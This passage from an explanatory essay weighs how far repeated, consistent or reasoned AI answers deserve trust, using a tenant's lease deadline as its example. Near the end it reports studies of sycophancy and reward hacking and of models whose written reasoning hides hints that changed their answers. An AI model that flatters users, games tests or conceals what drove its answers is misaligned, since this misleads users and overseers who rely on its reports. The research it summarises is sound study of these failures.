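Some of the agreement depended more on an option's position than on its content. Ding took 48 of the GPQA questions, shuffled the options into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each order. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and that of gpt-4.1 from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with so few questions, the margins of error overlap. But gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer was the same option in every order on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models also avoided the letter D, whichever option it labelled.

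A model with a habit like this can answer "B" fifty times out of fifty even if the content of option B has little effect on its choice. The tenant avoids this problem by asking for a date without listing options.

### A second model as a witness

Repeated answers from one model may share its misconceptions, but a different company's model might not have them. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made the same error on a question, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made that error too in only 9.6% of cases.

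Ding found much more overlap when he put 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, with ten samples each. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, compared with the 38% expected from their general preferences for certain answer letters. The figures were 67% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 50% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the Opus gap could be due to chance. Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only three to choose from than on open questions, which may explain part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' result. Asking a second model is probably a better check than taking an eleventh sample from the first, but two models that agree can both be wrong.

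The three Claude models showed the same pattern. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. By the arithmetic above, high agreement from Opus 4.7 has a ratio of about 1.3. Nearly all of Opus 4.7's low-agreement answers were wrong, but there were only about six of them.

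### Newer models, and the case for agreement

The gpt-4.1 models date from 2025 and got about half of these questions wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, most of them from professional exams, where the models were right 91% of the time. Their consistency score compares the answers to a question and to altered versions of it, such as a paraphrase or a translation, so it doesn't measure plain repetition. Of 23,170 results:

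| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Lower consistency | 1,577 | 801 |

For these models too, consistency only mildly supports an answer, but inconsistency is a strong reason to doubt it. High consistency appears in 93% of the right cases and 60% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for low consistency is 0.19, which is much stronger evidence than for any of the gpt-4.1 models. High consistency would raise the tenant's 79% to 86%, while low consistency would cut it to 42%, making her answer the more likely one.

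Agreement among repeated answers does predict correctness on average, and often well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples for each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. For two sizes of the open model Qwen3, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the odds of error were about eight times higher when consistency was low.

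Both findings are compatible with the modest ratios for high agreement. A set of test questions includes many easy ones, on which the samples agree and are right, and these raise the average considerably. The tenant is in a dispute, and disputes are rarely about easy questions. None of these studies measured the ratios on disputed questions alone. If disputed questions resemble the hard ones in GPQA, high agreement is weaker evidence that the answer she gets is right than the average suggests.

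Consistent answers can be more accurate on average and still include most of the errors. Someone who accepted only the high-consistency answers in Zhang and colleagues' data would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but would still accept 60% of all the errors. In medicine, these may include the dangerous ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 radiology questions to 34 models and scored the stability of each answer under repeated sampling, with 100 meaning that every sample agreed. Right answers averaged 94.9, while wrong answers that could have led to serious harm averaged 87.8.

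Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi found this by comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On GPQA, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong samples from the larger model gave the same answer from 61% to 74%, and this chance rose in all ten such comparisons. Agreement between samples also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user learns a little less from asking a reasoning model again.

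### The effect of temperature

How often the answers split also depends on the temperature setting. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small model trained to forecast news events. They asked it 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, accuracy stayed at about 37%, while self-consistency fell from 66% to 30%. A user who judged by the splits would have wrongly concluded that the model was less accurate at the higher settings in that range. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) likewise found that moving from temperature 0 to 1 changed the share of fully correct answers by less than half a percentage point in four newer models.

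Re-asking is uninformative at temperature zero, where *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) recorded perfect consistency for every model, including the weak ones, as expected. A programmer who sends questions straight to a model can often choose the temperature, and should report it along with how the answers split. The studies by Tan and colleagues, Althoubi and Ding used temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0.

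Chat assistants usually don't show the setting, so the tenant can't assume that Ding's ratios, measured at 1.0, apply to hers. She can get a rough idea of how much her assistant's answers vary by repeating a few questions of similar difficulty whose answers she already knows. If the answers vary even on questions the assistant mostly gets right, a 7-2-1 split is less alarming than it looks.

She could also ask for a confidence figure with each answer, but it's unclear how much that adds. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was consistently a better signal than self-consistency, the agreement between repeated answers, although both improved with more samples. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found self-consistency slightly ahead, but the difference was within the wide margins of error. In the forecasting experiment, stated confidence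 stayed near 50% at every temperature up to 1.6, well above the model's accuracy.

### When the majority answer is worse than a single one

It is tempting to let the samples vote and take the winner as the AI's answer. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the model has. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five samples is then right with probability

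10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five independent samples is right only 32% of the time. On questions like this, which the model tends to get wrong, a single sample is more likely to be right than the vote, and adding samples makes the vote less accurate. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the samples if the wrong samples are spread across different answers. If many of them give the same wrong answer, that answer can outvote the correct one.

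*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) collected 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from each of two small models. Taking the majority answer instead of a single one lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because it improved a great deal on a few questions. Agreement among the answers did not reliably show when to trust the majority. Where at least three quarters of them agreed, Qwen's majority was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, slightly less than where agreement was lowest. Llama was barely better than guessing on this test, so its figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

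The risk is smaller with stronger models. In Althoubi's experiment, fewer than half the samples were right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. On problems that a model mostly got right, voting almost never made the answer wrong. Giving more weight to samples that looked more confident didn't clearly beat a plain count in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that voting became less accurate at very high temperatures (1.1 and 1.3).

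The tenant's best estimate of the AI's answer is the majority answer, and the ratios above apply to that answer. Here it is 1 March, the same as the first answer. If seven of the ten samples had given 28 February instead, the first answer would have been unusual, and the AI would mostly have agreed with her, though 28 February is wrong.

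## Changing the question when every answer agrees

Suppose all ten of the tenant's fresh conversations had given 1 March. An eleventh would probably give it too, whether the AI counts the days correctly or habitually treats 90 days as three months. To find out which it does, she needs a question for which counting the days and counting the months give different answers.

She can move the lease by a year: "A lease signed on 1 December 2027 lets the tenant withdraw within 90 days, not counting the day of signing. What is the last day on which a withdrawal letter can arrive?" Because 2028 is a leap year, the 90th day is 29 February. An AI that treats 90 days as three months will answer 1 March again, and its two answers can't both be right because February is a day longer in 2028.

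### Four ways to change a question

*Rewording* changes the words of a question but keeps its meaning. The tenant could ask for "the ninetieth day after 1 December 2026". Newer models usually give the same answer to both wordings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios, though with so few scenarios the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

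Averages can hide changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the share of answers in each of three grading classes changed by less than 3 percentage points. Such shares stay level if as many answers improve as get worse, so the paper also uses a stricter measure, reliable accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets every version right.

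*Reversing* the question turns "Is 1 March in time?" into "Is 1 March too late?" A yes to both is a contradiction and exposes a model that tends to say yes. If the question lists options, reversing their order exposes the position habits that Ding found. The tenant can also work backwards by asking when a lease was signed if its 90th day is 1 March 2027. With factual questions, however, failing to answer the reversed version isn't a contradiction, because a model may know a fact in only one direction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention this "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

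A *linked question* has an answer that follows logically from the disputed answer. If the last day of a period is 1 March 2027, a letter on 2 March is late. The same number of days counted from the same date a year later must end on 29 February, because 2028 is a leap year.

*Surrounding facts* are facts that must be true if the answer is true. For 1 March to be day 90, February 2027 must have 28 days and the count must start on 2 December. If the AI says 1 December is day one, 1 March is day 91 by its own rule. The tenant can often look these facts up even when she can't look up the disputed answer.

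### What a contradiction proves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach, adapted from software testing, for AI systems too strong for people to grade. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

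Researchers tried this approach on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. Leela evaluated 200,000 such positions before and after rotation, and in 0.6% of cases the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a beginner who can't tell which side is ahead can see that at least one of those evaluations must be wrong.

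Language models contradicted themselves far more often when they forecast events. The table shows the share of strong violations, which are those that score above 0.2 on each check's scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording | Both wordings get the same chance | 31% | 13% |
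| Monotonicity | The number of people who have climbed Everest never falls | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | The chances of two events, alone and given each other, fit together | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simple checks but only slightly better on the most complex one, so you may need a less obvious question to test a stronger model. Both models are old now, but the pattern is still useful. Chance variation between samples explained less than 20% of the strong violations found by rewording questions.

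Which part of the question changes also matters. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues reworded one fact in each of 500 human-rights cases and gave them to a small model trained to predict whether a court would find a violation. Rewording a random fact flipped only verdicts that were already close to 50%, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. The tenant should therefore reword the counting rule first.

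She also needs a fresh conversation for each version, because seeing both questions at once can remove a contradiction without making the model more consistent elsewhere. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but its rewording violations rose from 13% to 17%. Before she counts two answers as a contradiction, she should check that both questions mean what she thinks. For example, a letter "sent" on 1 March and a letter "delivered" on 1 March may have different legal effects.

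### Why passing counts for less than failing

Suppose the AI's answer to a linked question contradicts its disputed answer 5% of the time when the disputed answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. In the other 70% of wrong cases, the same mistake produces a matching wrong answer. With these invented rates, a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 and lowers the chance that the AI is right from 79% to 39%. Consistent answers have a ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, and raise that chance only to 84%.

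Consistent answers are only weak evidence that an AI is right, because a false belief can also be consistent. An AI that treats 90 days as three months will give 1 October as the 90-day deadline for a lease signed on 1 July. It will also say that 2 October is too late and that a 90-day period ending on 1 October began on 1 July. These answers all agree, although the first is wrong.

A linked question should be easier than the disputed one. If the AI got the linked question wrong in 30% of the cases where its first answer was right, a contradiction would be equally likely whether that first answer was right or wrong, and the tenant would learn nothing from it. The leap-year question has this weakness. An AI that says 1 March for both years is right about 2027 and wrong about 2028, so the contradiction shows that its method is bad, not that its answer to her question is wrong. She still has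 a reason to count the days herself.

Asking many linked questions has the same drawback as re-asking until the AI agrees. If the AI gets each of ten questions right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one contradiction even when the disputed answer is right. Here too, the user should count the questions the AI passed.

### Consistency and accuracy across models

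Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ten logical checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. One of their two measures of inconsistency, averaged over the checks, correlated at 0.85 with forecasting error on prediction-market questions and at 0.66 on questions drawn from news articles.

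Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. A check on conditional probabilities tests, for example, whether the chance that a bill passes, times the chance that a court strikes it down if it passes, equals the chance of both. On the other measure, this check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.57 and 0.13 for rewording and 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. A forecaster that knows nothing can pass the two simpler checks, rewording and negation, by answering 50% to every question.

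These correlations compare whole forecasters, and they arise partly because better models do better at both tasks. They don't show how much more likely a particular answer is to be right if it passes, which is what the tenant wants to know.

### Neighbourhood consistency

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a measure from surrounding facts. They took 2,000 facts that don't change over time and wrote an average of about eight related questions for each, covering what the fact presupposes, what it implies and what belongs to the same topic. They sampled a model's answer to the main question 30 times and to each related question 10 times, then calculated

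S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of right answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and scores 100%, 90%, 90% and 50% on four related ones, S is 0.80. If it never gets one of the related questions right, S is 0.

They then took only the facts that a model had got right in all 30 samples and tried to mislead the model about them. In one setting, the model first saw other AI agents endorse a wrong answer or merely discuss it. In the other, it read misleading passages attributed to sources such as blogs or academic papers. The table shows how many answers were still right for the 35% of these facts with the highest S and the 35% with the lowest.

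| Model | Other agents: high S | Other agents: low S | Cited sources: high S | Cited sources: low S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 74% | 87% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 71% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 88% | 77% | 87% | 78% |
| OLMo2-32B | 81% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

Before the interference, accuracy was at least 99% in every group. Under interference, answers held up about 8 to 12 percentage points better when the model knew the surrounding facts. This difference could not have been detected from perfect agreement among 30 samples. In tests of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the gap did not shrink steadily as model size increased.

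The result is of limited use in a dispute because Xu and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate S, and they tried to mislead the models only on facts the models already had right. The experiment therefore shows which right answers are fragile, but not whether wrong answers tend to have a low S. The tenant can still use part of the method by asking the AI about surrounding facts that she can look up. If it gets several of them wrong, she has some reason to trust it less on that topic.

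### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from what a model believes, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two look equally strong in isolation. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a claim P as

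share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

where x runs over all the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability it gives to any statement it counts as true. A stability of 1 means that no such assumption dislodges the claim.

To estimate these probabilities, they trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither, including statements of the form "Given x, P". They did this for 12 models and three topics. In the typical model, stability averaged 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. A claim's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among equally probable claims, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 30 of the 36 model-topic combinations.

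A user can't read a model's internal activity, so she can't calculate this measure. A high value also wouldn't show that the AI is right, since a false claim can be stable if the model's other beliefs support it.

### Training models to be consistent

Most training scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues argue that developers should also score how well the answers to related questions fit together, for example by maximising

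ordinary score + λ × consistency score

where λ sets the weight given to consistency. To reduce sycophancy, a model could answer the same question with and without the user's opinion, and lose points if the two answers differed. Pres and colleagues concede that a model might learn to avoid contradiction by giving cautious answers that commit it to nothing, which is why they want ordinary training alongside. They also accept that the training could make models rigid, and that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

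Training a model to be consistent could make its consistency a better sign of truth. A false claim conflicts with many true ones, so a model that has to reconcile them loses less of what it has learned by dropping the false claim, provided it has learned the true ones well. Xu and colleagues offer some support for this. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had got wrong, and trained it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. Under interference, its accuracy on these facts averaged 61%, compared with 31% and 33% for two standard methods. But they warn that such training could also make a model keep a false belief when it is shown evidence that should correct it.

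There is also evidence that training can make a model more consistent without making it better. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, until the models confirmed wrong ones too. The consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, but it reduced reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, in 63% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit, which the training reinforces, while tricks for gaming a test vary from one attempt to the next.

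The sycophancy result may not carry over to ordinary chat assistants. Sycophancy rose by an average of 20 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training, but hardly changed in the versions that had it. Africa and Mani also note that in earlier work, two of the methods reinforced good behaviour in models whose answers to neutral questions were mostly free of sycophancy. Consistency training seems to strengthen whatever a model already does reliably, so a firmly learned factual error would probably survive it too, though Africa and Mani didn't test this.

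Even successful training could make the user's test less informative. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass every linked question. An answer that passes is right 89% of the time, and one that fails is right 60% of the time. Now suppose training removes every contradiction. If it settles all 30 failing cases correctly, 92 answers are right, which is a real improvement, but every answer passes and the test no longer separates good from bad. If it settles only half of them correctly, an answer that passes is right just 77% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

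Training is unlikely to remove every kind of contradiction. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, without retraining the model. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate. Pres and colleagues hope that training would generalise more widely. Until someone shows that it does, a linked question that the tenant invents about her own lease is probably a better test than a standard rewording, which developers are more likely to have trained for.

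## Asking for reasons and checking them

When the tenant asks how the AI arrived at 1 March, it gives its month-by-month count, with 30 days for December. She can check the count against a calendar and the wording of her lease. She then no longer has to trust the AI, because the letter is in time if every step holds. If she instead concludes from the orderly, confident reply that the AI probably knows what it is doing, she is still relying on trust as much as before.

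A *checkable reason* is a step, calculation or source that the user can verify without trusting the AI. It gives her evidence about the lease, so it can settle the question. Re-asking provides only evidence about the AI, which is usually weak. In the studies of repeated answers, high agreement never had a likelihood ratio above 2.

### A disagreement that counting settles

Suppose a man tests positive for an illness. He has read that the test detects 90% of cases, so he thinks he has a 90% chance of being ill. The AI says 15%. When he asks for its reasons, it gives three figures. Of the people who take the test, 1% have the illness. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it (its *sensitivity*) and for 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people tested:

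| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | 49.5 |
| Negative result | 1 | 940.5 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 people with a positive result are ill, or 15.4%. The rule for updating on a probe gives the same answer. The prior odds of illness are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the positive result's likelihood ratio of 18 (90/5) gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or 15.4%.

The man can redo this count on paper and see his mistake. He treated the share of ill people who test positive as if it were the share of people with positive tests who are ill.

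The three figures still need checking, and some affect the answer more than others. If the sensitivity were 100%, the answer would rise only to 17%. If the false positive rate were 1%, it would rise to 48%. If 10% of the people tested were ill, it would be 67%, and if a third were, it would be exactly the 90% he started with. The assumption that 1% are ill may be right for routine screening of healthy people, but it is probably much too low if he took the test because he had symptoms. He should therefore ask the clinic how common the illness is among people tested for the same reason.

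### Reasons a novice cannot check

Now suppose a user believes that one minor writer wrote an unsigned eighteenth-century pamphlet, and the AI names another. It explains that the punctuation matches the second writer's letters, that the printer often worked for him, and that the first writer was abroad at the time. This explanation may be as well organised as the count of 1,000 people, but the user has to take it on trust because she has no access to the letters or the printer's accounts.

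The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined a similar predicament, that of a novice who hears two experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates the *esoteric* statements in an expert's argument, whose truth the novice can't determine from her own knowledge, from the *exoteric* ones, whose truth she may be able to find out. He then describes two ways in which an argument can justify her in believing its conclusion:

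- In *direct argumentative justification*, she becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. The man with the positive test can do this.
- In *indirect argumentative justification*, she judges how the experts perform. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. She can infer this without being able to assess any of the rebuttals.

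The indirect route is Goldman's answer to John Hardwig, who held that a layperson can only rely on an expert blindly. Goldman grants that the novice lacks the expert's reasons, but argues that the novice may have her own reasons to think one expert has better reasons than the other.

This reasoning infers expertise from performance, then the truth of the conclusion from expertise. The first step is much weaker for an AI. A person who can answer every objection about eighteenth-century printing has usually had to study it, so her performance is evidence of her knowledge. A language model writes organised, confident prose on practically any subject, including those on which it is often wrong. If the user raises five objections about the pamphlet, she will probably get five fluent rebuttals regardless of who wrote the pamphlet.

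Goldman himself calls quick and smooth replies a problematic sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in the courts. Training a model towards the answers people prefer may create a similar incentive to sound convincing.

The user can still test exoteric statements, such as the pamphlet's date, which she can look up in a library catalogue. As with linked questions, a false detail is a good reason to doubt the claims she can't check, but a correct one does little to support them.

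### The claim that an AI cannot give reasons

In medical ethics, Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a physician can't resolve a disagreement through discussion with an AI system that gives second opinions on diagnoses. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more evidence. The AI system responds only to data, which in their words makes it "largely accurate but unchallengeable". The physician can't confirm its diagnosis or properly explain why she rejects it, yet she is responsible for the decision.

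They doubt that tools for interpreting such systems solve the problem. One such tool, LIME, summarises which features mattered most to a result, but the physician has to interpret those features as reasons, and her assumptions affect how she does it. She also shouldn't adjust the system's settings until its output looks sensible, because that would only confirm what she already believed.

Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which a physician must ask another physician if the AI contradicts her diagnosis and may proceed if it agrees. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the physician should not simply adopt that colleague's diagnosis.

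Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs reasons too. Two parties can reach the same diagnosis by different rules of thumb or by coincidence, and the physician can't tell which has happened without knowing how the AI reached its answer. They argue that if an unexplained disagreement calls for another physician, so does an unexplained agreement, and then the AI saves no time. The earlier count of 100 questions gives this objection some support, since the AI and the user were both wrong in 3 of their 66 agreements.

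Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use an imaginary case to raise a different difficulty. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient. Consulting a second physician might take too long, or that physician might suggest a third treatment. The two recommendations are also based on different information. The AI has compared the patient with many similar ones, and Dr Parker has heard the patient's worries about bleeding. Asking for reasons helps here because it shows what information each recommendation is based on.

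Conversational models weaken the claim that an AI can't give reasons. *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (Zohny, 2025) discusses AMIE, a Google system built on a language model, which sets out its reasoning and cites clinical guidelines. Zohny calls this *reasoning transparency* and says it lets people examine and contest a conclusion much as they would a colleague's. In a blinded study with simulated patients, 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed the guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of the physicians'. Zohny warns that some of the reasoning AMIE shows may be justification written afterward, and suggests that the citations may deserve more weight because users can check them.

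Part of Kempt and Nagel's own argument supports giving weight to checkable reasons. They say that a medical expert explains a diagnosis by pointing to evidence and theory, not by describing her thought process. By that standard, a guideline that applies to the patient is a reason even if an AI found it. Their worry about responsibility remains, since the AI can't be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Their worry about opacity also remains wherever the user can't verify what the AI tells her.

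### Checking an argument step by step

A user can check an AI's reasons in six steps:

1. **Write down your own steps before you read the AI's.** In a blog post on their proposal, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could work backwards to one that fits it. The tenant writes "31 + 31 + 28 = 90".
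2. **Ask for the few steps on which the answer depends.** A useful request is: "List the three to five facts or calculations that would change your answer if they were false, one per line." A long explanation often includes background that could be wrong without affecting the answer.
3. **Choose the step most likely to fail.** If you have two lists, start where they first differ. The tenant counted 31 days for December and the AI counted 30, so the dispute is about whether the day of signing counts.
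4. **Verify that step outside the conversation.** Use a calendar, a calculator or the document itself. If you ask the AI to check its own step, it may just write another derivation of the same answer.
5. **Open the cited source.** Find out whether it exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether it applies to your case. A guide to leases may be accurate and still describe another country's law.
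6. **Ask what would show the answer to be wrong.** For the lease, a good reply would be "a clause that counts the day of signing" or "a rule that the letter must arrive on a working day". Then look for it.

Checking the weakest step first makes a large difference. Suppose an argument has four independent steps, three of them 99% likely to be right and one 90%. The chance that all four are right is

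0.99³ × 0.9 = 0.87

In an example with invented numbers, verifying one of the strong steps raises the chance that every step is correct to only 88%, while verifying the weak one raises it to 97%. A user who checks only the addition, because it is easy, has barely tested an argument that depends on how she reads a clause.

If a step is false, the argument fails, but the answer may still be right, as it is when an AI treats the tenant's 90 days as three months. The tenant should correct the step and work out the result again before going back to her own answer.

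The last of the six steps may also produce false alarms, because an AI can nearly always think of something that might be wrong. Agolli argues that when an AI agent rejects one of its own conclusions when assessing itself, that may be a good reason to verify the conclusion but not enough to overturn it. Likewise, if the AI tells the tenant that the landlord's office may have been closed on 1 March, she should look up the day of the week and read what her lease requires, but shouldn't yet conclude that the letter was late.

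### The best case for the opposite answer

The user with the pamphlet can't verify most of the AI's steps, but she can test whether the quality of its explanation is any evidence for its answer. In a fresh conversation, she gives the AI the relevant facts and asks for the best argument that the first writer was the author. In another, she makes the same request for the second writer, in the same words. She needs both arguments because one written on request may differ in tone and length from the AI's original explanation.

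If the two cases look equally good, their apparent quality is no evidence for either answer. At least one of them argues for a false answer, so the AI can evidently write as persuasive a case for a wrong answer as for a right one, which gives a persuasive explanation a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The odds stay at 27 to 7 in the AI's favour even after the AI writes a persuasive case for her answer, because she asked it to argue that side.

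She should also be cautious if one case looks clearly better. A model may write a stronger case for the answer it would have given anyway, and then she learns little from the comparison that she hadn't already learned by re-asking. Some false answers are also easier to argue for than the truth, as in the medical question, where the 90% answer can be defended in one sentence but the 15% answer needs a table.

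When the subject is checkable, it is more useful to compare the two arguments at the point where they differ. Someone arguing for 28 February has to count 1 December as the first day, which the tenant's lease rules out. Someone arguing for a 90% chance of illness has to ignore the 990 healthy people or assume an illness rate far above 1%. In each case, the user can find a particular fact to look up. With the pamphlet, the difference may come down to letters she can't read, in which case the AI's reasons give her no grounds to move from 79%.

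### Whether an explanation is faithful

A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers often test for faithfulness by adding something to a question that shifts the model's answer, then looking for any mention of it in the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main earlier experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

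In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. They counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young extended this experiment to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of several hints pointing to the same wrong option. If its answer switched to that option, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the working acknowledged that it depended on the hint. On average it did in 70% of cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

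| Hint that changed the answer | Working that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 54% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expects it | 78% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without authorisation | 79% |

Models least often acknowledged the two hints that resemble what an ordinary disagreement with an AI contains: the AI's own earlier answer and someone's opinion.

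From these figures, a user can estimate how likely it is that an opinion changed the answer when the working doesn't acknowledge it. The professor's view changed the answer in 2,034 of 5,976 attempts, or 34%. The working acknowledged this in about 1,096 of those attempts but not in the other 938 or so. If none of the remaining 3,942 attempts claimed to depend on the professor, about 4,880 attempts had no acknowledgement, and the professor's view had changed the answer in 19% of them. The lack of an acknowledgement therefore lowered the chance of influence from 34% to 19%, but was far from ruling it out.

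The rates depend on how the working is judged. A second method, which searched the working for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an average rate of 83%, and 97% for the professor hint. It counted any passage that mentioned the professor, even if the model didn't admit to relying on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with the stricter judge, compared with the 39% Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

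The final answer may be less complete than the working. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are usually short, so they leave out most of the working, including the hint. If an assistant lets users open its working, they can look there for references to their own opinion.

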